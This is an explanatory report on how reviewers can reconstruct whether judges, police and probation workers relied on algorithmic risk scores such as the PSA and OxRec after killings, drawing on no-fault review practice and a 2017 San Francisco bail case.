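# Reconstructing how people relied on algorithmic risk scores after a critical incident in the justice system, without assigning fault

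## Risk scores in justice and what it means to rely on one

A risk score is a number or category that estimates the chance of a future event, such as a new offence or a missed court date. A fixed rule or a statistical model produces it from recorded facts about a person. Police forces, probation services and courts in several countries use such scores, but an officer, a probation worker or a judge still has to decide what to do.

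A critical incident is a death or other grave harm that leads an authority to look back at the decisions before it. For example, a man on bail kills someone, or a woman is killed by a partner whom police had rated a low risk. The authority may order a no-fault review, which tries to explain the incident and prevent others but is neither meant nor empowered to decide who is to blame. Reviewers will want to know whether people relied on the score, but "relied" can mean several different things.

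Three systems recur in this subject. In the United States, courts in a number of states use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at bail, when a judge decides on what terms an arrested person may go home before trial. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which supports courts that use the tool, it combines nine factors to estimate the chance of three outcomes: a missed court hearing, a new arrest and a new arrest for violence. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, going by *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. (The foundation's own leaflet, Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), has 1.5 million, probably because it counts every record the researchers assembled.)

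Spanish police use VioGén in cases of violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers a questionnaire, the software returns a risk level, and the police base their protection on that level.

Dutch probation workers began using the OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) in 2018 when advising prosecutors and courts about suspects and convicted people. It turns thirteen answers into a percentage chance of reoffending. Workers completed it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid). The probation organisations paused its use on 12 February 2026, after the inspectors found that the software had miscalculated the score from the start.

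Most tools of this kind are simple statistical formulas. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on risk assessment in criminal courts and concluded that most instruments now in use rest on older actuarial statistics. They could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how far each factor shifts the odds of an outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. The OxRec is also based on a weighted sum. For violent reoffending, being a woman takes 1.364 off the total and drug misuse adds 0.4117. A reviewer who has the answers and the version of the formula used at the time can recalculate the score years later, but has no such formula for working out how the person who read the score used it.

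The formulas predict only moderately well. Their accuracy is commonly measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. A killing after a low score therefore does not by itself show that the formula failed or that anyone misread the score. If a formula correctly gives each of a hundred people a 7% risk of violent reoffending, about seven of them will go on to commit violence.

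### From data entry to decision

In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 31-year-old man for stealing a car. He has another charge pending and one old conviction for a misdemeanour (a lesser offence), and he missed a court hearing last year.

A pretrial officer, who prepares the case for the court, enters the nine PSA factors. Under the *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018), Utah's staff answer all nine from the person's adult criminal history. Elsewhere, the software may pull some answers from a database. APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* warns that a faulty link between two systems produces wrong factors and so wrong scores. Courts that build their own software must run 200 test scenarios before they use it. A review therefore can't assume the inputs are correct, even when software filled them in.

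The software adds up points separately for each outcome. Four factors count towards a missed hearing: a pending charge, a prior conviction, a missed hearing in the past two years and one before that. Seven count towards a new arrest and five towards a violent one. Some factors count more than once, and a pending charge counts towards all three outcomes. The totals for a missed hearing and a new arrest are then converted to scores from 1 to 6, where lower is better, and the total for violence is converted to a yes-or-no flag. Say the man gets a 4 on both scales and no flag.

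A 4 on the PSA is a point on a scale, not a percentage. In the places where researchers developed and validated it, people who scored 1 on the two scales succeeded about 90% of the time, but a court new to the tool doesn't know its own rates until it has collected data. With the OxRec, by contrast, workers see both a percentage and a category. According to *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the risk of any reoffending within two years is low up to 29%, medium from 30% and high from 50%. For violence, medium starts at 10% and high at 30%. A difference of one percentage point can therefore change the category. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that setting the cut-offs is a normative choice that data can't settle.

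Someone also has to attach an action to the score before it becomes a recommendation. With the PSA, local policymakers do this in a Release Conditions Matrix. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* describes a grid that matches each combination of the two scores to a presumptive level of release, and a table that lists the conditions at each level. Suppose the man's county has three levels: no conditions, monthly check-ins, and weekly check-ins with an electronic tag. His two 4s put him on the middle level, whereas two 2s would have put him on the lowest.

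APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) exclude detention from the matrix, which a judge uses only after deciding to release someone. A judge who kept the man in jail would therefore not, strictly speaking, have rejected a PSA recommendation. Many counties also advise judges to consider a higher level for certain violent charges, whatever the scores. APPR accepts such guidance in its guide to the matrix, though it warns elsewhere against artificially inflating the presumptive levels. Where a county has such guidance, a strict order may reflect local policy more than the judge's own view.

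The next step is displaying the result. The *PSA Scoring App*, a program that automates the tool, calculates the scores, applies the county's matrix and prepares the report for the court. APPR requires the report to show the factor results and express the scores as a likelihood of success, not failure. The Dutch system automatically puts the percentage and the category into the probation report. The worker doesn't see the weights, so can't tell which answers raised the result.

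Finally, people make the decision. An American judge has the report, along with whatever the prosecutor, the defence lawyer and perhaps a victim have said. The Dutch process has more steps. The probation worker makes a final judgement of the risk and writes advice, the prosecutor may use that advice in demanding a sentence, and a judge rules. The inspectors found references to OxRec results in 97 published court rulings, so the results do reach some courts. Even a judge who never looks at the percentage may follow advice that relied heavily on the OxRec.

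A supervisor or colleague may check the work. The probation organisations describe a "four-eyes principle", under which a second person looks at the case. An American judge has no supervisor in that sense, though a pretrial agency can check whether its staff scored the case correctly. A colleague who reads a finished report has also seen the score, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

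### What a review has to ask

"Did they rely on the score?" bundles together at least five questions:

- Was the score available when the person decided?
- Did the person open it?
- How did the person understand it?
- Did the decision agree with it?
- Did it change the decision?

Knowing that a score was available rarely shows whether anyone read it, and knowing that someone read it rarely shows whether they understood it. The Dutch software puts the OxRec result into every report, so the score is almost certainly available, but a busy judge may never reach the appendix that contains it. Someone who does read a score can misread it. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid noted that Dutch probation workers use another tool, the STATIC-99R, for men in sexual-offence cases, and that its "high" category begins at a 19.6% chance of reoffending. The OxRec's "high" category for general reoffending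 begins at 50%. For the STATIC-99R, workers see the category and the points for each question, but no percentage. PSA scores can also be misread. A person charged with domestic violence gets scores for any new offence and any violent offence, but neither estimates whether he will attack the same partner again.

The last two questions on the list are the ones that people mix up most easily, and a few definitions keep them apart. *Agreement* means that the decision matches the score or recommendation, whatever the reason. *Reliance* means that the score changed the decision: without it, or with a different score, the person would have decided otherwise. *Deference* goes further, in that the person adopts the score in place of their own assessment of the case. An *override* is a decision against the score or recommendation, or a change to the risk level that the tool produced. *Escalation* means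 passing a case to a supervisor or another body because of its risk. (A four-eyes check that happens in every case is not escalation.)

The table below lists six invented ways the hearing could have gone in the example of the man and the car. The third column gives what the judge would have ordered if the scores had been 2 and 2.

| What happened | Order, with scores of 4 and 4 | Order, had they been 2 and 2 | Agreement | Reliance |
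|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge never opened the report and always orders monthly check-ins after a missed hearing | Monthly check-ins | Monthly check-ins | Yes | No |
| The judge settled on monthly check-ins from the file, then read the report | Monthly check-ins | Monthly check-ins | Yes | No |
| The judge wavered between no conditions and monthly check-ins, and the scores tipped it | Monthly check-ins | No conditions | Yes | Yes |
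| The judge took the level from the grid without weighing the case | Monthly check-ins | No conditions | Yes | Yes, by deference |
| The judge started from the grid and went one level up because the prosecutor described threats | Weekly check-ins and a tag | Monthly check-ins | No (override) | Yes |
| The judge disregarded the grid and chose the strictest level on the facts | Weekly check-ins and a tag | Weekly check-ins and a tag | No (override) | No |

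The court's file will normally contain what is in the second column but nothing from the third. The first four hearings produced the same order, although in two of them the score did not affect the decision. In the fifth, the scores influenced the judge even though she went against the recommendation and could give a reason. She started from the grid's level and adjusted from there, so lower scores would have led her to a different decision. Psychologists call this anchoring. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid saw a risk of it with the OxRec, because the software showed workers the result and immediately asked for their final judgement.

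One should expect high agreement between a risk tool and its users even if the tool influences nobody. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as $f(X)$, where $X$ stands for recorded facts such as age and criminal history. They write the judge's own prediction as $g(X, U, \varepsilon)$, where $U$ is what the judge can see and the tool cannot, such as remorse, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, such as fatigue. Both predictions depend on $X$, so a long criminal record will push them in the same direction. Dutch probation workers' final judgements matched the OxRec in 78% of cases, but the inspectors said they could not establish whether those judgements would have been different without the tool.

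In the same notation, the effect of a tool is the difference between $D_H$, the decision a person makes alone, and $D_{H+M}$, the decision the same person makes with the tool. In any case where the person saw the score, only $D_{H+M}$ happened, so $D_H$ has to be inferred.

The definition of reliance has two parts because removing a score and changing it can have different effects. Without a score, the judge in the fourth row would have had to think the case through, and she might well have ordered monthly check-ins anyway. If so, removing the score would not have changed the order, but lowering it would have. The comparison to make is with no score if the concern is that the court used a tool at all, and with the correct score if the concern is that the score was wrong.

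These questions apply to every decision in the chain, not just the last. Suppose the county lets pretrial officers release people with low scores on their own authority, and the officer escalates this man's case to a judge because of his two 4s. The officer has relied on the score, even if the judge never opens the report.

### Why the conditions of the decision matter

Whether someone relies on a score depends on the person, the formula and the decision conditions. Decision conditions are the information, screen, workload, time and rules the person had at the time, and the consequences they expected. For example, a judge who reads the file first on a quiet morning may go straight to the grid when there are forty cases to hear before lunch.

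The Dutch workplace shows how such conditions can favour following the score without anyone being careless. Official policy was that the OxRec supported workers' judgement and did not replace it. Workers were free to depart from the score, but they had to give an argument for doing so. A training podcast told staff that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that workers who saw medium risk where the tool gave low could check whether the percentage was only a point or two short of medium, and adjust their judgement on that basis. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid concluded that the tool's role seemed more prescriptive than purely supportive, but some of the five workers its inspectors interviewed said that departing from the score was certainly possible.

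A reviewer who leaves out these conditions will tend to read agreement with the score as laziness and an override as courage or recklessness, depending on how the case ended. Hindsight bias makes this worse, because people judge an outcome to have been more foreseeable once they know it. The conditions are also of practical use to a no-fault review, since an organisation can change a screen or a rule about written reasons much more easily than it can change its staff. It is harder to say how much each condition matters, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found substantial gaps in what researchers know about how judges' responses to these tools vary between people and settings.

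This bears on a claim the Dutch government made about the faulty OxRec scores. In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), State Secretary A.C.L. Rutte, a junior minister, told parliament that nobody could establish in retrospect whether the errors had led probation workers to give different advice. His reason was that advice always rests on a human judgement, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards. Three weeks later his successor gave parliament the same reason in an exchange published as Struijs and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026).

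The claim is right in one sense, because nobody can replay what a probation worker was thinking in 2021. But reliance, as defined above, depends on what the worker would have decided with a different score. It may be possible to find that out, at least roughly or for many cases taken together, without recovering the worker's thoughts.

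## Reviews that explain an incident without assigning fault

To find out whether a score changed a decision, a reviewer will usually want to ask the person who made the decision. After a killing, that person has good reason to answer carefully, because an officer sounds negligent if they admit to going along with the score and reckless if they admit to having doubted it. No-fault reviews try to make it safer to answer honestly by leaving blame to other proceedings.

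### Aviation, hospitals and local rationality

Reviews that explain an incident without assigning fault are modeled on air accident investigation. Its rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. According to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the sole objective of an investigation is to help prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. A court may still punish a pilot, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires court proceedings to be separate from the investigation.

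The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) defines the "causes" of an accident as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to it, and identifying a cause does not imply fault. An investigator can therefore write that a pilot closed the wrong valve without ruling on whether the pilot was at fault. The preamble adds that nobody should use a person's statements to investigators against that person, as far as national law allows. It also promotes a *just culture*, in which people can report what went wrong without fear of punishment for honest mistakes. As most safety specialists use the term, a just culture still allows punishment for gross negligence and deliberate violations.

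American hospitals apply the idea to "sentinel events", meaning unexpected deaths or serious injuries, or the risk of them. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research arm, explained in *Testing a Concept and Beyond* (2015) that a hospital must carry out a root cause analysis of each one. The analysts ask what happened, why it happened and how to prevent a repeat. They keep asking "why" so that they don't stop at the last person who handled the case.

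Safety researcher Sidney Dekker supplied much of the theory behind these reviews. *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'* sets out his principle of local rationality, which holds that what people did made sense to them at the time, given what they knew, what they were paying attention to and what they were trying to achieve. The reviewer has to find out why it made sense, because the same circumstances will probably lead the next person to do the same thing.

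One example is a Dutch probation worker who thought a man's risk was medium but wrote "low" after seeing a low OxRec score. Her training and the duty to justify any departure from the score both favoured following it. These conditions explain what in hindsight looks like simple deference to the tool, but they don't make "low" the right answer. Local rationality, the idea that people's actions made sense to them at the time, is an assumption, and an imaginative reviewer can make any decision look sensible. The explanation therefore needs evidence of what she saw, knew and had time for.

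The aviation model may also fit the justice system less well. Hollway and Grunwald (2019), in *Applying Sentinel Event Reviews to Policing*, point out that detailed rules guide nearly every decision on a commercial flight, and that a pilot is likely to be among the first hurt in a crash. Police officers have wide discretion, and some abuse it. A judge setting bail also has wide discretion and rarely bears the physical risk of a wrong release.

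### Sentinel event reviews in American police forces and courts

In 2011 the National Institute of Justice began to study whether police, prosecutors and courts could review their failures the way hospitals do. In criminal justice, a sentinel event is a bad outcome that signals weaknesses in the system and probably resulted from several errors. It can be a wrongful conviction, a police shooting or the release of a dangerous prisoner, and near misses also count.

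Three years later, teams in Milwaukee, Philadelphia and Baltimore volunteered to try one review each, without federal funding. *Paving the Way* (Browning, Feucht and colleagues, 2015) collects what they learned. A team needs senior people who can change policy and front-line staff who know how the work is really done. Junior staff may find it hard to speak in front of their bosses, so a team might recruit them in pairs. A facilitator whom everyone trusts leads the meetings, and members don't send substitutes. The team builds a timeline and tries to agree on the weaknesses behind the event. In a bail case, the team would also need whoever set the release matrix and whoever maintains the software, since both shaped what the judge saw.

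Hollway and Grunwald describe the Philadelphia review in detail. Hollway moderated it, so their account is partly an insider's. In December 2000 gunmen killed seven people in a house on Lex Street. Police arrested four men based on a false confession and a survivor's mistaken identification. Another man truthfully confessed three weeks later, but the four innocent men spent 18 months in jail. The review began in 2014, long after the lawsuits had ended.

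Thirteen reviewers took part, among them police, prosecutors, court officials, three defence lawyers and a reporter who had covered the case. The organisations would not show one another their files, so each showed them only to the moderator, who promised not to pass them on. The moderator assembled a timeline, which the team used to choose whom to interview. Interviewers from outside the team spoke to twenty people, and the moderator reported back, leaving out names where possible.

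The reviewers then agreed on eight contributing causes in about two hours. They needed a further three-hour meeting to describe those causes in language that blamed nobody. Each recommendation had to address a cause of error in this case, and any of the organisations could veto it.

One finding was that a leadership post in the Homicide Division had been vacant, so the investigation lacked a second layer of supervisors who might have challenged the confession. An interviewer with police experience elsewhere was the first to notice this. Reviewers of a decision informed by a risk score would do well to check for similar vacancies, since requiring a second person to check a decision is of little use if nobody holds that post.

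McGarrell, Hipple and colleagues (2021), in *Sentinel Events*, studied reviews that they helped run in Detroit, Indianapolis and Milwaukee. All three cities found weaknesses and made changes. Indianapolis, for example, began to let officers of any rank call off a pursuit, which previously only a supervisor could do. In Detroit, the reviewers found that some defendants had entered a youth diversion programme several times, although police and prosecutors believed that each person could use it only once. They also found that prosecutors were not giving priority to chronic violent offenders. The city responded with a risk assessment of people arrested for gun crimes, to guide prosecutors' decisions. A no-fault review can thus lead to a new risk tool, and a later review may have to examine how prosecutors relied on it.

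The study tested whether such reviews were feasible and useful, but did not measure whether they prevented later harm. It drew on only a small number of interviews (McGarrell, Hipple and O'Brien, 2023, *Sentinel event reviews*). Many participants complained about the time the meetings took, and one police official thought the proposal sounded like "some type of sociological analysis". Neither this work nor Hollway and Grunwald's describes a review that examined how somebody had used a risk score, so the method is untested on that question. The National Institute of Justice's research plan ended in 2021, and the institute has no plans to publish an update, according to its *Sentinel Events Initiative Demonstration Project*.

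### Why pending lawsuits limit the choice of case

A killing by someone on bail or under supervision may lead to a murder trial and to a lawsuit against the agencies involved. In the United States, the parties to a lawsuit can demand documents from each other before trial. Hollway and Grunwald warn that, without special legal protection, an agency may have to hand over a review's findings, data and statements. The reviewers can sign a confidentiality agreement, but Browning and colleagues note that a subpoena may override it. If a parole agency explains frankly why it released someone, the other side could use that explanation against it in court.

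In Indianapolis, a team had prepared to review a homicide whose suspect was under correctional supervision at the time. A key partner worried about pending litigation, and the organisers cancelled the meeting a week beforehand. The city then confined its reviews to matters inside the police department. Such cases can sometimes be reviewed, however. *What Criminal Justice Can Learn From Its Bad Outcomes* (Doyle and Starheim, 2018) mentions a Milwaukee review of a homicide by a minor under supervision.

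All three of the original pilot teams picked older cases. In such cases the legal danger has mostly passed, but memories have faded, records have gone missing and some of the people involved have left. Delay could be especially harmful when reviewing the use of a risk score, because the software version and access logs from the day of the decision may disappear before the courts hear the last appeal.

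The Vera Institute of Justice's *Potential challenges for implementation in correctional facilities*, written about suicide and self-harm in custody, rates the added legal risk of a review as fairly small. Someone suing a jail can usually get the medical records anyway, and in New York the mandatory reviews of deaths in custody too, so one more review may reveal little that is new. This is less reassuring for reviews of how people relied on risk scores, because if no record exists of how a judge used a score, the review may create the only evidence by asking her.

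Hollway and Grunwald want state legislatures and Congress to pass laws protecting review material. Almost every state already similarly protects hospital peer reviews, in which doctors examine one another's work. Victims could still demand the original records and base lawsuits on them.

### Who has to speak, and where the statements can go

The American reviews are voluntary. In England and Wales, several kinds of review can follow a death, and their legal powers differ a good deal. The table compares them with the American reviews.

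| Review | Who has to speak | What the public sees | Where statements can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sentinel event review | Nobody | Whatever the participants agree to publish | Possibly to a court, by subpoena, unless local law protects them |
| Coroner's inquest | Anyone the coroner summons, although witnesses may refuse to incriminate themselves | Normally the whole hearing and the conclusion | To employers, regulators and police, since witnesses speak in open court |
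| Serious Further Offence review | Nobody by statute, but probation staff answer as employees | Usually nothing, though the probation service shares its findings with victims or bereaved families | To a separate disciplinary process, and sometimes to a coroner |
| Domestic homicide review | No individual, although a minister can direct an agency to take part | An anonymised report | To police or prosecutors if relevant to a criminal case, because no statute shields them |
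| Health Services Safety Investigations Body | Anyone its investigators require to answer, except where the answer might incriminate that person | A final report that does not assess blame | Outside the investigation only in limited circumstances, chiefly by order of the High Court |

A coroner's inquest avoids assigning fault in its conclusion more than in its hearings. Under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, the conclusion must not appear to decide anyone's civil liability or a named person's criminal liability. But witnesses answer questions in public, often from lawyers for the family and for the agencies. The coroner normally suspends the investigation during a homicide prosecution and need not resume it afterwards, so a killing by someone on probation does not always get a full inquest.

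The probation service carries out a Serious Further Offence review after prosecutors charge someone under its supervision with murder or another grave offence. The reviewing manager looks for lessons but also checks whether staff met the required standards, so the review meets only half of the definition of no-fault. A worker who says she adopted the risk score without much thought is telling her employer, which is also assessing her work.

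Domestic homicide reviews are held under the Domestic Violence, Crime and Victims Act 2004, and a 2024 Act renames them domestic abuse related death reviews. An independent chair leads a panel drawn from several agencies, and each agency that had dealt with the victim or the perpetrator writes an account of its involvement. The panel may therefore learn a police officer's reasons for a risk rating only from a colleague's summary.

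England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body comes closest to the aviation model. Its investigators can compel interviews, and the Health and Care Act 2022 forbids them to disclose what people tell them, with narrow exceptions. Even a coroner must apply to the High Court for a statement, and the court weighs the interests of justice against the harm to future investigations. None of the other reviews in the table gives police officers, probation workers or judges comparable protection.

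Protection is not absolute in transport either. The current edition of Annex 13, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), has an appendix on protecting investigation records. In the UK, *The Civil Aviation (Investigation of Air Accidents and Incidents) Regulations 2018* (2018) prohibit inspectors from knowingly disclosing protected records. But the EU rule on accidents at sea, *Article 9 Confidentiality*, allows an authority to release witness statements if it finds an overriding public interest. Investigators can therefore honestly promise witnesses strong protection, but not complete secrecy.

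### Whether protection makes people say more

The best-known figures come from Denmark, which changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report incidents in confidence and without punishment. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the national air traffic service, described a rise from about 15 reports a year to more than 900 in the first year after the change. However, the law also made it an offence not to report, so protection from punishment can't explain the whole increase. Reporting a near miss is also much easier than explaining to a stranger a decision to release a man who went on to kill.

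Evidence from criminal justice is weaker. The National Institute of Justice argues that reviews that look for someone to blame lead people to hide errors, which is plausible, but it gives no measurements. Hollway and Grunwald expect people to be more candid once they no longer face liability, but they had no second review to compare with the Lex Street review. By the time of that review, the lawsuits were over, participation was voluntary, and the moderator had promised not to quote anyone by name without permission. About half of the people invited for an interview still declined, including officers who had important roles in the investigation.

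Some people stay silent for reasons that have little to do with the law. McGarrell and colleagues found that junior staff may hesitate to point out a mistake in a meeting for fear of embarrassing a superior. A statute that keeps statements out of court would not help them much, but a private interview might.

There is better evidence that legal exposure can prevent a review, as it did in Indianapolis. None of these cases tests whether protected people also describe their use of a score more accurately. Even a worker with nothing to fear can misremember what she thought when she saw the score.

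### How to word a finding

Suppose a draft report contains this sentence: "The officer ignored the risk score and released a dangerous man." A no-fault version might read:

> The officer released the man at 13:40 based on the arrest file. The score, a 5 for new arrest, reached the officer's screen at 14:05. The procedure allowed officers to decide before a score arrived, and the software did not alert them when one did.

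"Ignored" implies that the officer saw the score and dismissed it, which the times rule out. "Dangerous" reflects what everyone learned later. The new version still makes clear who released the man. It also identifies two things the police could change, the procedure and the missing alert.

A second draft sentence reads: "The judge blindly followed the algorithm." Here the reviewers know less, and the finding should reflect that:

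> The judge ordered monthly check-ins, the level the county's matrix gives for two scores of 4. She had forty cases that morning. The pretrial report did not mention the threats described in the police file. The reviewers could not establish whether she would have issued a different order without the scores.

The first draft treated agreement with the score as deference to it, without any evidence. The rewrite reports the agreement, describes the conditions in which the decision was made, and leaves open whether the decision-maker relied on the score. Softening the tone alone would not have achieved this. For example, a sentence like "Opportunities were missed to consider wider information" avoids blame but gives the court nothing to act on.

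Browning and colleagues report that members of the pilot teams found it helpful to say "problem" or "issue" rather than "mistake". In the Lex Street review, some interviewees believed that prosecutors had deliberately and unlawfully hidden the second investigation, with its true confession, from the four jailed men. The reviewers found that a judge had orally allowed the lead prosecutor to withhold the information for a time, to protect a federal gun investigation. The case then passed to another judge, who did not know about this exception because nobody had written it down. The team proposed a checklist for handing cases over.

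That account is more useful than the accusation, but it does not disprove it. The prosecutor knew about the exception and did not tell the new judge. By the time of the review, the prosecutor was terminally ill and could not take part, and the team chose not to speculate about his motives. A careful no-fault finding can leave open whether someone also acted in bad faith, but it should not suggest that the question is settled.

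### Accountability and its objectors

Bereaved families often want someone to answer for the death, and a report that lists eight causes but blames no one can seem evasive. Hollway and Grunwald cite research on medical litigation in which many victims cared most about telling their story, learning why the error happened and preventing another. This suggests that a good explanation matters to many victims, though it won't satisfy all of them. Reviewers also need to listen to the people affected. The Lex Street team did not interview the wrongly jailed men or their families, to spare them further distress, and Hollway and Grunwald acknowledge that the review lacked their perspective as a result. Domestic homicide reviews, in contrast, invite families to contribute.

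No-fault language can also protect institutions. In Philadelphia, the right of veto led the reviewers to drop several recommendations and edit nearly all the rest. In Indianapolis, the police department reviewed itself after the cancelled meeting. The obvious remedy is an investigator independent of the agencies, as EU law requires in aviation. A review could also publish its members' disagreements, so that one organisation can't delete a finding. But agencies may then refuse to join, at least where nobody can compel them.

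Blame may also shift elsewhere, often to the last person in the chain. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. An explanation like "human error", which Milwaukee's chief prosecutor gave for one bail decision, stops at that person. Everyone can instead agree to blame the tool, since this threatens no one's career. But people chose the tool, set its cut-offs, tested it or failed to, and told staff how far to trust it. A review of the OxRec that stopped at the miscalculation would leave out the training and the screen that encouraged workers to follow the result. Reviewers therefore need to ask the same questions about managers, suppliers and policymakers as about the person who signed the decision.

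The main answer to the demand for accountability is to keep the no-fault review, which explains what happened, separate from the work of a disciplinary body or court, which gathers its own evidence and decides on blame. Hollway told the National Institute of Justice in 2015 that discipline belongs in a separate process. But he and Grunwald also describe a combined model, in which reviewers look for weaknesses in the system and then examine individual misconduct. This is risky because whatever a witness says in the first part is available in the second.

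Hollway and Grunwald borrow two tests for judging individuals from the psychologist James Reason. The tests apply only if the person departed from training, policy or established practice. The *intentionality test* asks whether the departure was deliberate. The *substitution test* asks whether a competent colleague with similar training could have responded the same way. If a colleague could have, the right response to an accidental departure is usually to console the person, and coaching is often enough for a deliberate one. A deliberate departure that fails the substitution test normally calls for discipline or dismissal. The tests would not apply to a Dutch probation worker's reasoned override of the OxRec, because policy allowed it.

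A panel will usually rely on its own opinion when it applies the substitution test, which means judging whether a comparable colleague would have made the same decision. A replay, in which comparable decision-makers receive the original case file without the outcome, could supply evidence. If nine out of ten decide as the officer did, the result protects him, but if that many decide differently, a review meant for learning has produced an argument for his dismissal. Reviewers who plan a replay should decide beforehand whether a disciplinary panel may see the result.

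## Two bail decisions in San Francisco and Milwaukee

Two American bail decisions show how much an outsider can reconstruct from only officials' statements, court papers and news reports. In San Francisco in 2017, a judge released a man whom staff had scored too low on the PSA. In Milwaukee in 2021, a court commissioner, an official who handles early hearings, set a low bail for a man with a high-risk PSA rating. Each man took part in a killing within three weeks. Most of the people quoted about these cases either faced blame or wanted to assign it, so documents deserve more weight than recollections where the two differ.

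### San Francisco: agreement with a wrong score

San Francisco adopted the PSA in May 2016. The San Francisco Pretrial Diversion Project, a non-profit under contract to the sheriff, completed it and gave it to the judge with other papers on the case. Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, describe the version used there in 2016 and 2017. Its four recommendations, from least to most restrictive, were release without active supervision, minimum supervision, "assertive case management", and "Release Not Recommended", an option the current version lacks. Assertive case management required a person to report four times a week, at least twice in person.

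Police arrested Lamonte Mims, 19, on 4 July 2017. The Voice of San Francisco, a commentary site citing court records, reported that they arrested him at about 2:30 a.m. for possessing two handguns in a car. Mims was already on felony probation. Prosecutors charged him on 7 July, and on 11 July he appeared before Judge Sharon Reardon. ABC7 News reported that staff of the Pretrial Diversion Project showed the assessment to the judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. Reardon released Mims to assertive case management. According to a National Public Radio (NPR) story carried by WGBH, a Boston station, she was following the assessment's recommendation.

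On 16 July Mims and Fantasy Decuir robbed Edward French, a 71-year-old film scout who was taking photographs at Twin Peaks, a hilltop viewpoint. Decuir shot and killed him. A court later sentenced both to life without parole for the murder, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Fantasy Decuir and Lamonte Mims Sentenced to Life*.

Nancy Rubin, who ran the Pretrial Diversion Project, soon admitted that its staff had scored Mims incorrectly. The ninth PSA factor, whether the person has a prior sentence to incarceration, was marked "no" when it should have been "yes". ABC7 News wrote that Mims himself had answered "no", The Voice of San Francisco attributed the mistake to counties' inability to share data, and Rubin told NPR that someone had miscalculated the number of days he had spent in jail. Rubin's account is the most plausible, because she promised in a letter to the court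 to retrain staff in how jail sentences appear on RAP sheets, California's records of arrests and prosecutions. That retraining would make little sense unless the sentence was on the sheet and somebody misread it.

KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates* gives the best account of what the correct score would have been. Mims scored six, which put him in the orange zone of the county's grid, meaning release with conditions. The missing jail term would have added two points and put him in the red zone, meaning no release. The six is presumably a raw total, because the PSA's final scale stops at six and two more points could not have raised a final score of six. It must also be the total used to predict a new arrest, because *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* (Skog and Lacoe, 2021) shows that a prior sentence counts only towards that outcome.

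Rubin's letter supports this. French's sister, who received it, told ABC7 News that the agency would not have recommended release if the assessment had been correct. The right recommendation was therefore almost certainly "Release Not Recommended". An outsider can't repeat the calculation, because KTVU did not publish all nine answers or the score for a missed hearing. A reviewer with the completed form probably could, since Lum and colleagues used scanned forms from the same period to reproduce the violence flag and the effects of the charges in more than 99% of cases.

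The gun charge probably made no difference to the recommendation. San Francisco had a list of charges, such as murder and robbery, that led to "Release Not Recommended" regardless of the scores. The city added possession of a firearm by someone barred from having one only in September 2017, two months after French's death. Skog and Lacoe don't say why. If the rule had existed in July, it would probably have covered Mims as a convicted felon, and the wrong answer about jail would not have changed the recommendation.

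Reardon had more information than the score. Rubin told KTVU that the assessment was part of a much larger packet that included the criminal history and RAP sheets. The agency had an interest in pointing this out, since it moves some of the responsibility to the judge. Still, the packet probably did show the jail sentence, though on the kind of sheet that the agency's own staff had misread. A judge could easily read such a sheet without noticing that it contradicted one of the nine answers.

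KTVU quoted part of the hearing transcript. When the court asked for his position, the prosecutor, Ryan King, said that he had reviewed the assessment and that it appeared "to take into consideration all of the materials in my file". He said that if the judge released Mims, Mims should have to report at least four times a week to begin with, which is the rate under assertive case management.

King's reply is the clearest evidence that anyone at the hearing had read the assessment. He also assured the judge that it matched his file. Either the file did not mention the jail sentence or he did not notice the discrepancy. French's sister later complained that nobody had opposed the release. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the district attorney at the time said he disagreed with the release, although his office had not argued for or against it.

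French's partner, Brian Higginbotham, later said that Reardon had called Mims dangerous at the hearing and remarked that he had been in a car with guns at two in the morning. This account is presumably second-hand, because Higginbotham had no reason to attend a hearing held before French died. The full transcript would show whether she said it. If she did, she had formed her own view of the danger and was not simply deferring to the score. But she may still have relied on the score, if it persuaded her to release a man she had doubts about.

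Others treated reliance as a fact. NBC Bay Area reported that the judge "was relying on a report" from the agency, and San Francisco's public defender said the recommendation was the basis for the release. Eric Siddall, a Los Angeles prosecutor, told NPR that judges find it very hard to go against a tool "couched in science". Siddall's county did not use the PSA, and neither he nor the public defender cited anything Reardon had said about it. The court declined to comment on the tool or its use.

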